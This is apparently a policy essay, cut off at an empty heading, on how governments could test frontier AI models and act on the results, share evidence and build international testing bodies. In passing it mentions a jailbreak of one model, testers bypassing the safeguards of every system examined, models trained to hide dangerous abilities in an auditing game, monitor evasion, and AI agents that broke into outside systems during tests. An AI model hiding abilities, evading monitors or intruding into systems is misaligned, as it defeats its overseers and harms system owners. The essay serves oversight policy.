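Anthropic and METR at least told readers that something was missing, but CAISSI suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. Congress started asking why in August, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The White House didn't respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI.

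CAISSI may have good reasons for its silence. It has had little money and no stable leadership, and some of its work may now involve the classified hacking test that President Trump ordered in June. But a foreign government can't tell whether CAISSI has stopped testing, has found nothing, or has found something alarming and told only the White House. This silence is worse for other governments than heavy redaction would be, because they don't even know which questions to ask.

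A short public notice would remove much of the uncertainty at almost no risk. It could name the model, the date, the fields tested and the office that holds the result, without giving a score. CAISSI could issue one for every model it tests, on a fixed schedule, so that a notice wouldn't suggest that the model was dangerous. If a model's existence is still secret, the notice might have to wait until the day of release.

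### Can anyone trust a redacted result?

The objection to redacted results is that readers must take a conclusion on trust, often from someone with an interest in it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in hiding its methods. METR has less to gain, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR admitted criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Readers know only from METR that, midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

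But wider access makes leaks more likely. Suppose each reader of a full report has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. With five readers, the chance of a leak is about 5%. If each of the Network's ten members had five readers, it would be 39%. That would be far too high for a method of attacking the internet's encryption, but it might be acceptable for a table of interview findings about research productivity, because ten governments could then check the work.

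Secrecy is therefore most justified when a reader could use the material to hurt people and defenders need time to prepare. The encryption findings fit this description, at least until the most important systems have moved to new standards. Anthropic's redactions are harder to judge. If the redacted data would help competitors develop dangerous models faster, publishing it could harm the public as well as the company. But only someone who has seen the data can tell whether it would, and so far the company has made that judgment itself.

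A second evaluator with the same access would help in both cases, as long as it could say publicly whether the full evidence supports the conclusion. When governments share results with each other, at least one evaluator should come from another country, because a foreign government has little reason to believe two offices that answer to the same president.

Each redaction should also carry a reason and a review date, such as "Trade secret, review in twelve months", so that others can challenge it. The report's author can publish a digital fingerprint of the full report on the first day. This is a short code calculated from the text, and changing even one word would change the code. When the secrecy ends, anyone can recalculate the code to confirm that nobody has altered the report. The fingerprint wouldn't show that the report was right, but it would prevent the author from correcting a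 bad forecast without being detected before others could read it.

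## When does a test result justify government action?

A government that has read the full evidence still has to decide what to do about it. A model that fails a safety test may be harmless, and one that passes may be dangerous. The likelihood of each mistake depends on how accurate the test is and how common dangerous models are.

### From a result to a probability

Suppose a government tests 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous. The test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. These error rates are invented, because nobody knows the real ones for frontier models.

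| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| **Safe** | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| **Total** | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 170 flagged models are dangerous, or 47%, even though the test catches 80% of the dangerous models. Safe models are so much more common that a 10% false alarm rate flags 90 of them, more than the number of dangerous models flagged. Of the 830 cleared models, 20 are dangerous, or 2.4%.

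A second, independent test with the same error rates would flag 64 of the 80 dangerous models that the first test flagged, but only 9 of the 90 safe ones. A model flagged twice therefore has an 88% probability of being dangerous. If the second test clears a model that the first one flagged, the probability falls to 16%, which is still higher than the 10% before any testing.

If the second laboratory uses the same questions and the same faulty grader, it will flag the same 170 models, and the probability will stay at 47%. Most second tests probably fall between this case and full independence. If the second test repeats the first result half the time and is independent otherwise, two positive results raise the probability to 59%.

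Governments can also start from different estimates of how many models are dangerous. After the same positive result on the same test, a government that starts at 1% should put the chance that the model is dangerous at about 7%, while one that starts at 30% should put it at 77%. So two governments can fully accept each other's tests and still disagree about what to do. If each published its starting estimate along with the result, they would at least understand why they disagreed.

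### When action pays

The basic rule is that action is justified when the probability of harm, multiplied by its size, exceeds the burden of acting. Since few measures prevent all of the harm, a government should count only the part that a measure would prevent.

The mildest response is to run more tests. A government can also require stronger safeguards, delay the release, restrict it to vetted users, or have the company withdraw a model already on the market. Suppose a dangerous model would cause $2 billion of damage, and three of these responses have the costs and effects in the table below. The last three columns show the expected gain from each response after one negative result, one positive result, and two independent positive results.

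| Response | Cost | Harm prevented | Gain at 2.4% | Gain at 47% | Gain at 88% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger safeguards | $50m | 50% | −$26m | $421m | $827m |
| Restricted release | $200m | 70% | −$166m | $459m | $1,027m |
| Withdrawal | $1,200m | 80% | −$1,161m | −$447m | $203m |

After two positive results, withdrawing the model passes the basic rule, but restricting its release is much better because it costs $1 billion less and prevents almost as much harm. A government therefore has to compare each measure with the next milder one, as well as with doing nothing. If the damage would be $20 billion, withdrawal becomes the better choice once its probability passes 50%. Stronger safeguards are then worth their cost even for a model that the test has cleared, because a 2.4% chance of losing $20 billion is an expected loss of $480 million.

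The same figures also give the value of a second test. After one positive result, with $2 billion at stake, the government does best to restrict the release, for an expected gain of $459 million. If it tests again before deciding, it can restrict the release after a second positive and choose stronger safeguards instead after a negative, which raises the expected gain to $507 million. The second test is therefore worth doing if the test and the wait for it cost less than $48 million, but it would be worth nothing if it had the same blind spot as the first.

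Delaying a release helps only if somebody uses the time to test the model, improve its safeguards or prepare defences. For open-weight models, governments have to decide before release, because nobody can withdraw the models afterwards.

The answer also depends on whose losses the government counts. If only a fifth of the $2 billion in harm would fall on the developer's home country, restricting the release after one positive result would save that country $132 million but cost $200 million. The home government would have no selfish reason to act, even though the restriction would save the world as a whole more than it cost. This is a strong argument for agreeing on thresholds internationally.

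Multiplying the probability of a harm by its size is a less reliable guide to action when the harm is extreme. If the possible loss is almost unlimited, even a tiny probability can justify nearly any restriction, and a small error in estimating that probability can change the decision. Thresholds set in advance are cruder, but they are harder to adjust to suit a company or a minister.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

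The US government took the strongest of these measures on 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed an order that ruled out mandatory licensing. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain US approval before letting foreign nationals use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the order also covered foreign staff of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries.

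Anthropic cut off all users the next day because it couldn't check their nationality at scale, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Lawfare calls the episode the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. On 26 June the department let some organisations use Mythos 5 again. In a letter quoted by Tech Policy Press, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners. The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and both models were available again on 1 July.

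From the published accounts, outsiders couldn't tell how well the reported jailbreak of Fable 5 worked or what the model could do without its safeguards. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Anthropic said the government believed it had found a way to jailbreak the model, but argued that the risks were no different from those of models already on sale and that a "narrow potential jailbreak" was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

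Those missing facts matter because a jailbreak alone is weak evidence that one model is more dangerous than another. UK AISI's testers have got past the safeguards of every system they examined. If a test flags every model, a flag doesn't change the probability that a model is dangerous, which stays at 10% in the example above. Anthropic made essentially this objection. The government could have answered it, without revealing the method, by showing that the bypass was unusually easy or that the abilities it exposed were unusually dangerous.

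The government had a case for acting before it had a full report. If a bypass really had exposed a powerful hacking tool to hundreds of millions of people, waiting weeks could have been worse than an unnecessary shutdown, which the government could reverse. But the order was poorly targeted. As written, it would have let an American criminal keep using the models while shutting out a British cyber defender, and in practice it shut out both. Limiting access to trusted partners from the start would have been more proportionate.

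The government published no reasons, which also invited suspicion about its motives. According to R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Just Security notes that some people suspected a link between that dispute and the later action, since it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic. A standard published in advance would have protected the government from this suspicion, and it would have protected the company too.

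The legal basis was doubtful too. The department's theory was that giving a foreigner access to a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review objects that a model's future outputs don't exist yet, and that the department's own export bureau has said potential access of this kind is not a release. Commerce could have put the models on its list of controlled items instead, but the Trump administration eliminated the entry that would have covered model weights when it rescinded a Biden-era rule in May 2025. Phillips-Robins, a critic quoted in Gizmodo, says export laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products" and that the administration should ask Congress for a law.

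The order also affected other companies. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, now considers the government's testing framework voluntary "in name only". R Street, a right-leaning think tank, similarly described the June order as the mandatory preclearance that Trump had disclaimed, with even less process.

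### What the EU can do

The EU has the written procedure that Washington lacked, but has hardly used it. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model and its source code. It can do this to investigate a systemic risk, or when a company's documents are not enough to show whether the company complies.

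If the Commission's evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level, Article 93 then lets it ask the company for safeguards. The Commission can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. For these stronger measures, the article doesn't repeat the evidence requirement and requires only that they be necessary and appropriate. The Commission would be wise to apply at least the same evidence standard to them. Before requesting any measure, it can open a structured dialogue, in which the company may offer commitments that the Commission can make binding.

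If a company with $2 billion in revenue refused to comply, the maximum fine would be about $60 million (3% of its revenue), well below the $200 million that restricting a release cost in the example above. The power to keep a model off the European market is therefore probably the stronger threat.

The first major case may come from the summer's hacking incidents. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December, said the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. The main evidence is already public, because both companies disclosed that their agents had got into outside systems during tests. But if the AI Act does not cover models under research, the Commission would lack the power to act, even with good evidence of a danger.

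An investigation into whether a company broke the rules also serves a different purpose from a safety test. The Commission can fine a company for withholding information about a model even if the model is harmless. If a company reports everything on time but its model is dangerous, the Commission can address the danger only through Article 93.

### Amodei's waiting period

American proposals differ mainly in what would trigger action and who would decide. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable." It proposes a law based on risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the industry's overall pace.

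Under the principles described in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), the government could block a model's release, training or use inside the company if the risk to the public was unacceptable. A defined administrative process would guard against "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", which fairly describes what critics saw in June. Amodei doesn't say how likely or severe a harm would have to be to count as unacceptable. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators had already drafted a power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws, whereas Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed.

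Under the speed limit, a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait before using it to develop the next one, even without any finding of danger. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted only 14 days for itself. Anthropic has reason to be cautious about waiting longer on its own. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's remark that even six weeks is "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. If the wait applied to every company, none would fall behind its American rivals. For competition with China, Amodei relies on export controls and better security.

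An automatic wait suits a danger that tests are bad at finding, because it gives testers time to look before the model helps build its successor. The law would have to define a "much more capable" model carefully. If the trigger were a 10% improvement on the previous model, a company could make six 9% improvements and end up 68% ahead without ever waiting. Measuring each model against the last one that completed a wait would prevent this. Even a precise trigger could fail politically. The White House once proposed a 90-day government review before release, but Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* records that the final order allowed only 30 days.

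### The leaked bill

The text that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, set a much higher standard. The government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

A court would protect companies from a repeat of what happened in June, and a judge could demand to see the evidence in private. But this standard conflicts with the rule that weighs harm against cost. If the judge applied the usual civil test of "more likely than not", one positive result, at 47%, would fail however large the harm, while two independent positives, at 88%, would pass. With $20 billion at stake, restricting a release would be worth the cost at a probability of less than 2%. The word "imminent" causes more problems, because a government may need months to prepare for a danger it already foresees.

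A better arrangement would let an agency impose a short hold immediately but require court approval to extend it. The burden of proof could then rise with the length and cost of the restriction.

According to *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Amodei admitted in a post of 7 December that Anthropic should not have presented the text as something resembling a complete bill, and that its provisions on overriding state law were too broad. He said the company would support the five elements of his November plan in state and federal legislation.

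### OpenAI's limits and perplexity

OpenAI proposes limiting how far AI can exceed human ability and raising that limit as oversight improves. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that people's control over their own future is a reason both to keep building AI and to set such a limit. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase.

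*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for comparing developers' models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to each word that actually came next. If a model gave four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/256, the geometric mean is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. This means its average uncertainty was the same as for a choice among four equally likely words.

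Developers would agree on a perplexity that no model may go below until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specific milestone. Unlike the computing-power thresholds in current laws, perplexity captures progress that comes from using computing power more efficiently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one measure among several, and quotes a METR employee's point that much of the recent acceleration comes from such efficiency gains.

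But perplexity measures a model after pretraining, in which it learns to predict text, so it misses gains from later reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that laws based on the scale of pretraining would work less well as companies turned to other methods.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes Pachocki's idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but sees three drawbacks. Kaplan illustrates the first with older OpenAI models. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss (another way of expressing perplexity) than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of overall ability, compared with 149 for o3. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although it was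 the weaker model.

The second problem is that companies can cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z". Suppose words containing "Z" make up 1% of ordinary text, and the model gives each of them a one-in-a-million chance instead of one in eight. Its perplexity would rise from 8 to about 9, but it would be just as good at writing attack code. If the law banned models with a perplexity below 8.5, this change would make the model legal.

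Kaplan's third objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warns that developers could use the wait to find better ways to train. Progress might then jump when the limit was lifted.

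Pachocki acknowledges several of these problems, including the difficulty of comparing laboratories and the gains that pretraining doesn't capture. Larsen and colleagues still think a simple perplexity limit would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing development. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are all harder to measure than perplexity but more directly related to the danger.

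The proposals would treat a model that one test has flagged, and that has a 47% chance of being dangerous, in very different ways.

| Rules | After one positive result |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission could evaluate the model and ask for safeguards, restrictions or withdrawal |
| Amodei's plan | The government could block the model if it judged the risk unacceptable; the wait before research use would depend on ability alone |
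| Leaked bill | No block, unless a court found an imminent catastrophic risk |
| OpenAI's limits | No effect, unless the model crossed a shared limit |

Governments could combine these approaches. They could use a measure of ability, which is quick to calculate, to decide which models need a waiting period and serious testing. The test results could then determine the response, and a court would review any restriction that lasted more than a few weeks.

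### The charge of regulatory capture

Since Anthropic and OpenAI are proposing rules for their own industry, critics suspect they want to hold back competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation to its own advantage. In the conservative commentary *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), the Patriot Post also asks who would gain most from the rules. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) describes a chilly reception for the plan outside Anthropic.

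It is reasonable to worry that testing requirements will favor large or leading developers. If testing and audits cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while one with $200 million would spend 10%. A company that helps write the tests can also choose ones its own models pass, and a limit on the pace of progress benefits whoever is ahead when it begins.

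Amodei replies that voluntary restraint can't protect the public, because a single company that defects can cause harm. "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies", he writes, at least as a complete solution. He also says that Anthropic, without a law requiring it, delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, saanyaojha dismissed the same accusation over an earlier essay and saw a genuine sense of duty.

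The delay is some evidence of sincerity, since it gave rivals time to catch up, but it is not strong evidence. Anthropic chose the length, and its waiting period is still less than a quarter of the shortest one it wants the law to require. Investors don't seem to have expected the plan to hurt the company. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, though a single morning's price could have many causes.

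The design of the rules matters more than a company's motives, because a waiting period could be worthwhile even if it also helped Anthropic, and a sincere company could still propose a bad test. Lawmakers can reduce the risk of regulatory capture by exempting small developers whose models are far from the frontier, having the government choose the tests and the testers, and publishing the thresholds for action. They can also watch which version of its proposals Anthropic lobbies for, since a dangerous model would have been much harder to block under the text it circulated privately than under the plan it later published.

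## What form could an international testing system take?

The plans in Washington and Brussels would let a government act on a dangerous model in its own market. Countries that use the model but have no frontier developer would still depend on someone else's tests. An international system could give them reliable information and perhaps a say. Most proposals follow one of four designs.

A network of national institutes is the loosest form. Its members test models themselves, compare methods and share what they choose to. With mutual recognition, countries also accept one another's results, so a developer doesn't have to repeat the same test in each country. Under certification, inspectors examine a country's rules and regulators instead of its models, and a country that falls short can lose access to other markets. A central body would test models itself, with its own staff.

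Suppose the company behind Heron, the imaginary American model, plans to release Heron 2 in eight weeks. Governments have agreed that a model needs stronger safeguards if it completes a certain simulated attack in at least half its attempts. An American laboratory records three successes in ten attempts, and a British one records six.

| | Stronger network | Mutual recognition | Certified countries | Central body |
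|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who gets notice** | The American institute, which alerts the other members | The American regulator, which alerts its partners | The American regulator | The central body and the American regulator |
| **Where the tests happen** | In any member institute to which the company gives access | In approved laboratories, which may be abroad | In laboratories that the American regulator chooses | On the company's servers, with the body's own testers |
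| **Who sees the result** | Members, as far as the American government allows | All partner regulators, in a standard file | The American regulator, and later perhaps auditors | The body's testers, with a summary for members |
| **Who decides** | Each government | Each government, using the same measurements | The American regulator, under an international minimum standard | The body issues a finding, and governments enforce it |
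| **How a dispute ends** | The institutes compare records, but nobody can rule | Another approved laboratory repeats the test | Auditors examine the regulator, probably after the release | The body repeats the test, and a panel rules |

The two laboratories' results may differ only by chance. If Heron 2's true success rate is 45%, two teams using identical methods will differ by three or more successes out of ten about a quarter of the time. But one score is below the threshold and the other above it, so someone has to settle the matter before the eight weeks end.

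### A stronger network

The existing Network has run joint tests and written guidance, but its members don't have to tell one another about an upcoming model or share what they find. A stronger version could require both. The American institute would alert the others as soon as it heard about Heron 2, and the British one could ask for access weeks before the launch.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024, online July 2025) suggests giving the AI summits a permanent secretariat, which could follow up between summits and check whether companies were keeping their promises. At present, each host government runs the secretariat for its own summit. The institutes could also specialise, with one concentrating on biology, for instance, and another on how models work inside. This would save money, but it would be safer to have two institutes in each field,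 because if only one could test for biological dangers, nobody could check its results.

Governments could strengthen this network within months because it doesn't need a treaty. But it is weak when its members disagree. If the Americans and the British compared their records and still couldn't explain the gap between their scores, the company would quote the score of three and its critics would quote the six.

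### Recognising one another's laboratories

Britain can rely on an American result only if it trusts the laboratory that produced it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) creates that trust among governments that have little of it by approving national laboratories, to which its inspectors can send samples for analysis. According to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, a laboratory needs outside accreditation, usually under the ISO/IEC 17025 standard, and has to keep passing the organisation's tests. In one such test, according to Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*, laboratories have 15 days to identify any suspected chemical weapons compounds in six samples. One laboratory prepares the samples and another evaluates the answers.

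The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) requires a designated laboratory's last three test grades to be three As, or two As and a B. Its *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia and Iran. Four of the 29 were temporarily suspended. Iran's laboratory had three As, while Japan's had two Cs and a B, which did not meet the requirement. Rival countries can rely on one another's laboratories for AI testing too, if every laboratory takes the same test and a bad grade has consequences for any of them.

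An AI version could build on the auditing game that UK AISI has played. An organiser would train some of a set of six models to hide a dangerous ability, then ask each laboratory to identify which ones. A laboratory that guessed at random would get all six right only once in 64 tries on average. Because the organiser would know the right answers, it could grade every laboratory, at least on how well it finds planted problems. Chemical laboratories normally have to take a test once a year, but AI grades would need to expire quickly, because a team that could examine last year's models may struggle with this year's.

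AI models are also easier to copy than chemical samples. This lets every laboratory examine exactly the same model, whereas two portions of a soil sample may differ. But a thief with one copy could run the model indefinitely and pass it on, so approved laboratories should normally test Heron 2 on the company's servers.

Some of the institutions that countries would need to recognise one another's AI tests already exist. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) identifies two accreditation networks, IAF and ILAC, through which countries accept one another's certificates for other products, though both would have to extend their work to AI. A few American lawmakers have also begun to define who may assess AI systems, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). California passed a law in September 2026 that creates a registry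 of AI auditors, who will have to register by 2029. Connecticut plans a pilot with up to five approved verification organisations. A federal discussion draft would have CAISI license auditors to examine frontier models twice a year. Foreign regulators could use these lists to decide whose results to accept, provided that auditors had to pass a test of skill to be listed.

A larger obstacle is that countries regulate different things. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the rules in the jurisdictions it covers address similar subjects but differ in nearly everything else. Of the 17 jurisdictions that define which models they regulate, 15 do so with a written description or by the kind of content a model produces. Only the EU and South Korea set a numerical threshold for a property of the model itself. A model such as Heron 2 could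 therefore be regulated as a model in one country and treated as an ordinary product in another.

Drug regulators have dealt with a similar problem by agreeing on what evidence to require and leaving decisions to each country. National drug laws came first, sometimes after a disaster. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that the United States made approval before sale compulsory only after the medicine sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. In 1990, regulators and companies from Europe, Japan and the United States began to harmonise their testing rules through what is now the International Council for Harmonisation. A company can now send largely the same technical file to several regulators, which still decide separately and sometimes disagree. Under a similar system for AI, Britain could accept an American laboratory's measurement of Heron 2 without accepting the American government's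 view that the model was safe enough.

Recognition shouldn't mean that only one laboratory tests each model. South Korea and Singapore found out which of their results were fragile only because both ran the same scenarios. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which runs a recognition scheme for electrical products, forbids countries to duplicate one another's tests, so that no country can use extra testing as a trade barrier. That rule is sensible for electrical products, but a similar rule for AI models would prevent this kind of comparison.

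It also matters who picks the laboratory. Suppose three approved laboratories have an 80%, 80% and 40% chance of detecting a danger in Heron 2. A company that knew this and wanted a clean result would choose the weakest. If the partner governments drew one laboratory at random, the chance of detection would rise from 40% to 67%. If they drew two, and the laboratories' mistakes were independent, it would be 91%. The head of the OPCW chooses which laboratories receive real samples, and the organisation doesn't publicly disclose which ones took part.

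### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or models. To qualify, a country would need laws that met a minimum standard and a regulator able to enforce them. Certified countries would refuse to import products containing AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

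The model for an international testing system is civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results. It does not ground planes itself. But the US Federal Aviation Administration can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if it concludes that the country's oversight doesn't meet ICAO standards. China and the EU have related policies. An international auditor can therefore work without enforcement powers, as long as countries with large markets act on its standards.

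Trager and colleagues would also require a country to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it could obtain a certificate. Governments usually hesitate to punish a country that breaks an agreement, because each would rather let another bear the cost. If the restrictions were already in law, they would apply automatically, and a government that didn't want to impose them would have to act to stop them. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if one key market left the system, others might follow.

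Certification would appeal to governments that fear espionage mainly because it would protect secrets well. The company would tell the American regulator about Heron 2, and the regulator would arrange the tests and decide what to do. International auditors would study how the regulator worked and wouldn't need to see the company's training methods.

An audit would do little, however, about the British score of six. Britain could complain that the American regulator had ignored good evidence, but auditors might agree only a year later, after the company had replaced Heron 2 with something stronger. Audits are better suited to finding a regulator that keeps making the same mistake than to judging a model before its release.

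The auditors would also have to examine how each country's laws work in practice. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, judges countries on 11 practical outcomes as well as on their legislation. An AI auditor could ask how many frontier models a regulator had tested before release, and how often its scientists' conclusions changed after political officials had seen them.

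The threat of trade restrictions is weaker for AI than for airlines. Officials can turn back an aircraft, but they may not be able to tell whether an imported accounting program uses a model from an uncertified country. Trager and colleagues recognise that software is harder to control than physical goods. The threat is also least convincing against the United States, the country that matters most, because few governments would cut their businesses off from American AI if the United States lost its certificate.

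### A central body with its own testers

Belfield's most ambitious proposal is an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has inspected nuclear facilities since the Cold War. The AI agency would set safety standards, monitor whether companies and countries followed them, and help more countries benefit from the technology.

It would grow in five steps:

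1. National institutes test a generation of frontier models.
2. They develop the Network so that they can share data and test together.
3. Governments use the AI summits to agree on common safeguards.
4. The agency checks whether companies comply, at first by comparing their published documents with what they promised.
5. Inspectors begin trial visits to large data centres.

A separate Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to take part, since members wouldn't export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a country that failed the agency's checks. Belfield argues that this would be a strong incentive because only a handful of companies can make the chips or the machines that produce them. Stockpiling chips wouldn't help a country for long, as each generation is soon out of date.

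With a central agency, the company would notify the agency as well as its own regulator. The agency's testers would work on the company's servers, where they would rerun the attack and examine why the two laboratories' results differed. This is the most direct way to settle the dispute over Heron 2. Enforcing the finding would be harder. The IAEA can refer violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and three other countries have a veto. Trager and colleagues consider this route too political and want a faster one for AI.

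The IAEA's history shows the danger of inspecting only what countries declare. After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned that Iraq had hidden nuclear sites. The agency then began to consider intelligence from governments in its assessments, while keeping its own ability to verify that intelligence. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes how inspectors can also take environmental samples and verify design information in countries that have accepted an extra agreement called the Additional Protocol. An AI agency that tested only the models that companies reported would have missed the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in. It would need a right to ask about internal models and a way to detect large undeclared training runs.

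Belfield suggests starting with remote checks. A computer would send a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a late reply would suggest that a chip was busy with undeclared work. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was calculating. Later, inspectors could visit to check that nobody had tampered with the chips. Belfield acknowledges that these methods assume frontier models will keep needing enormous amounts of computing power. If better algorithms let a developer train a dangerous model in a modest data centre, inspectors who watched only the largest sites would miss it.

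Nuclear inspection also grew slowly. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 but did not settle its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, thirteen years later by Belfield's count. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not exist thirteen years before December 2026. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers worry about AI developing faster than institutions can respond.

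The politics of AI inspections would also differ from those of nuclear inspections. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspections verify the declarations of countries without nuclear weapons, and the countries that already had them supported inspecting the others. An AI agency would have to inspect the leaders in AI, which have the most secrets to lose. Trager and colleagues note that some countries are believed to have used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology, and they expect similar fears about AI.

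*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), written before any of the institutes existed, concluded that a body with binding powers to make rules, settle disputes and enforce decisions would suit the problem best. But governments wouldn't agree to one until they had settled its purpose and membership, so the paper proposed an organisation that would start as a place for debate and gain powers as support grew. A more hopeful 2025 proposal by Robinson, cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, calls for immediate negotiations between the United States and China, leading to a UN-convened agency by 2028.

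### Microsoft's proposal

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (8 December 2026) called for legally mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Developers would still run their own tests, and independent evaluators would check them. The company's president, Brad Smith, said that the technology sector has "created a system that no one within it controls" (Giella, *Microsoft warns AI companies can't be trusted to police themselves*, 2026).

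Microsoft's international plan is closest to mutual recognition. Governments would agree on compatible test specifications, standards of evidence and qualifications for evaluators, and hold joint exercises. They would then recognise credible assessments from abroad where the requirements and methods were equivalent. Countries would also report severe incidents using the same categories and fields, name national contact points and rehearse their response together.

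Microsoft has a commercial interest in such a system because it develops AI models and sells access to computing power, and it would save money if one assessment opened many markets. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the company's partnerships with the American and British institutes and its work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Microsoft also wants governments to build on existing industry practices and draw on industry expertise from the start. Governments would keep the authority to decide, but developers would have an early influence on the tests they would later have to pass. If Microsoft's models were less advanced than its competitors', mandatory testing at the frontier would also burden the competitors more. Trager and colleagues' paper is linked to Microsoft too, since two of its twelve co-authors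 worked there.

Some of Microsoft's other proposals would cost it money. For example, cloud providers would have to find out who was renting very large amounts of computing power and who ultimately controlled it. An industry can also have selfish reasons for supporting a good rule. The American law of 1926 that made some aviation certification compulsory benefited passengers, but *Frontier AI Auditing* recounts that aviation leaders championed it because they believed aircraft would never reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards.

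The word "equivalent" needs the most care in Microsoft's plan. Two hacking tests with similar descriptions may differ tenfold in their token budgets. If developers could decide which tests were equivalent, they could use recognition to choose the easiest one. Governments should make that decision, preferably after both laboratories have tested the same model.

### Money, staff and votes

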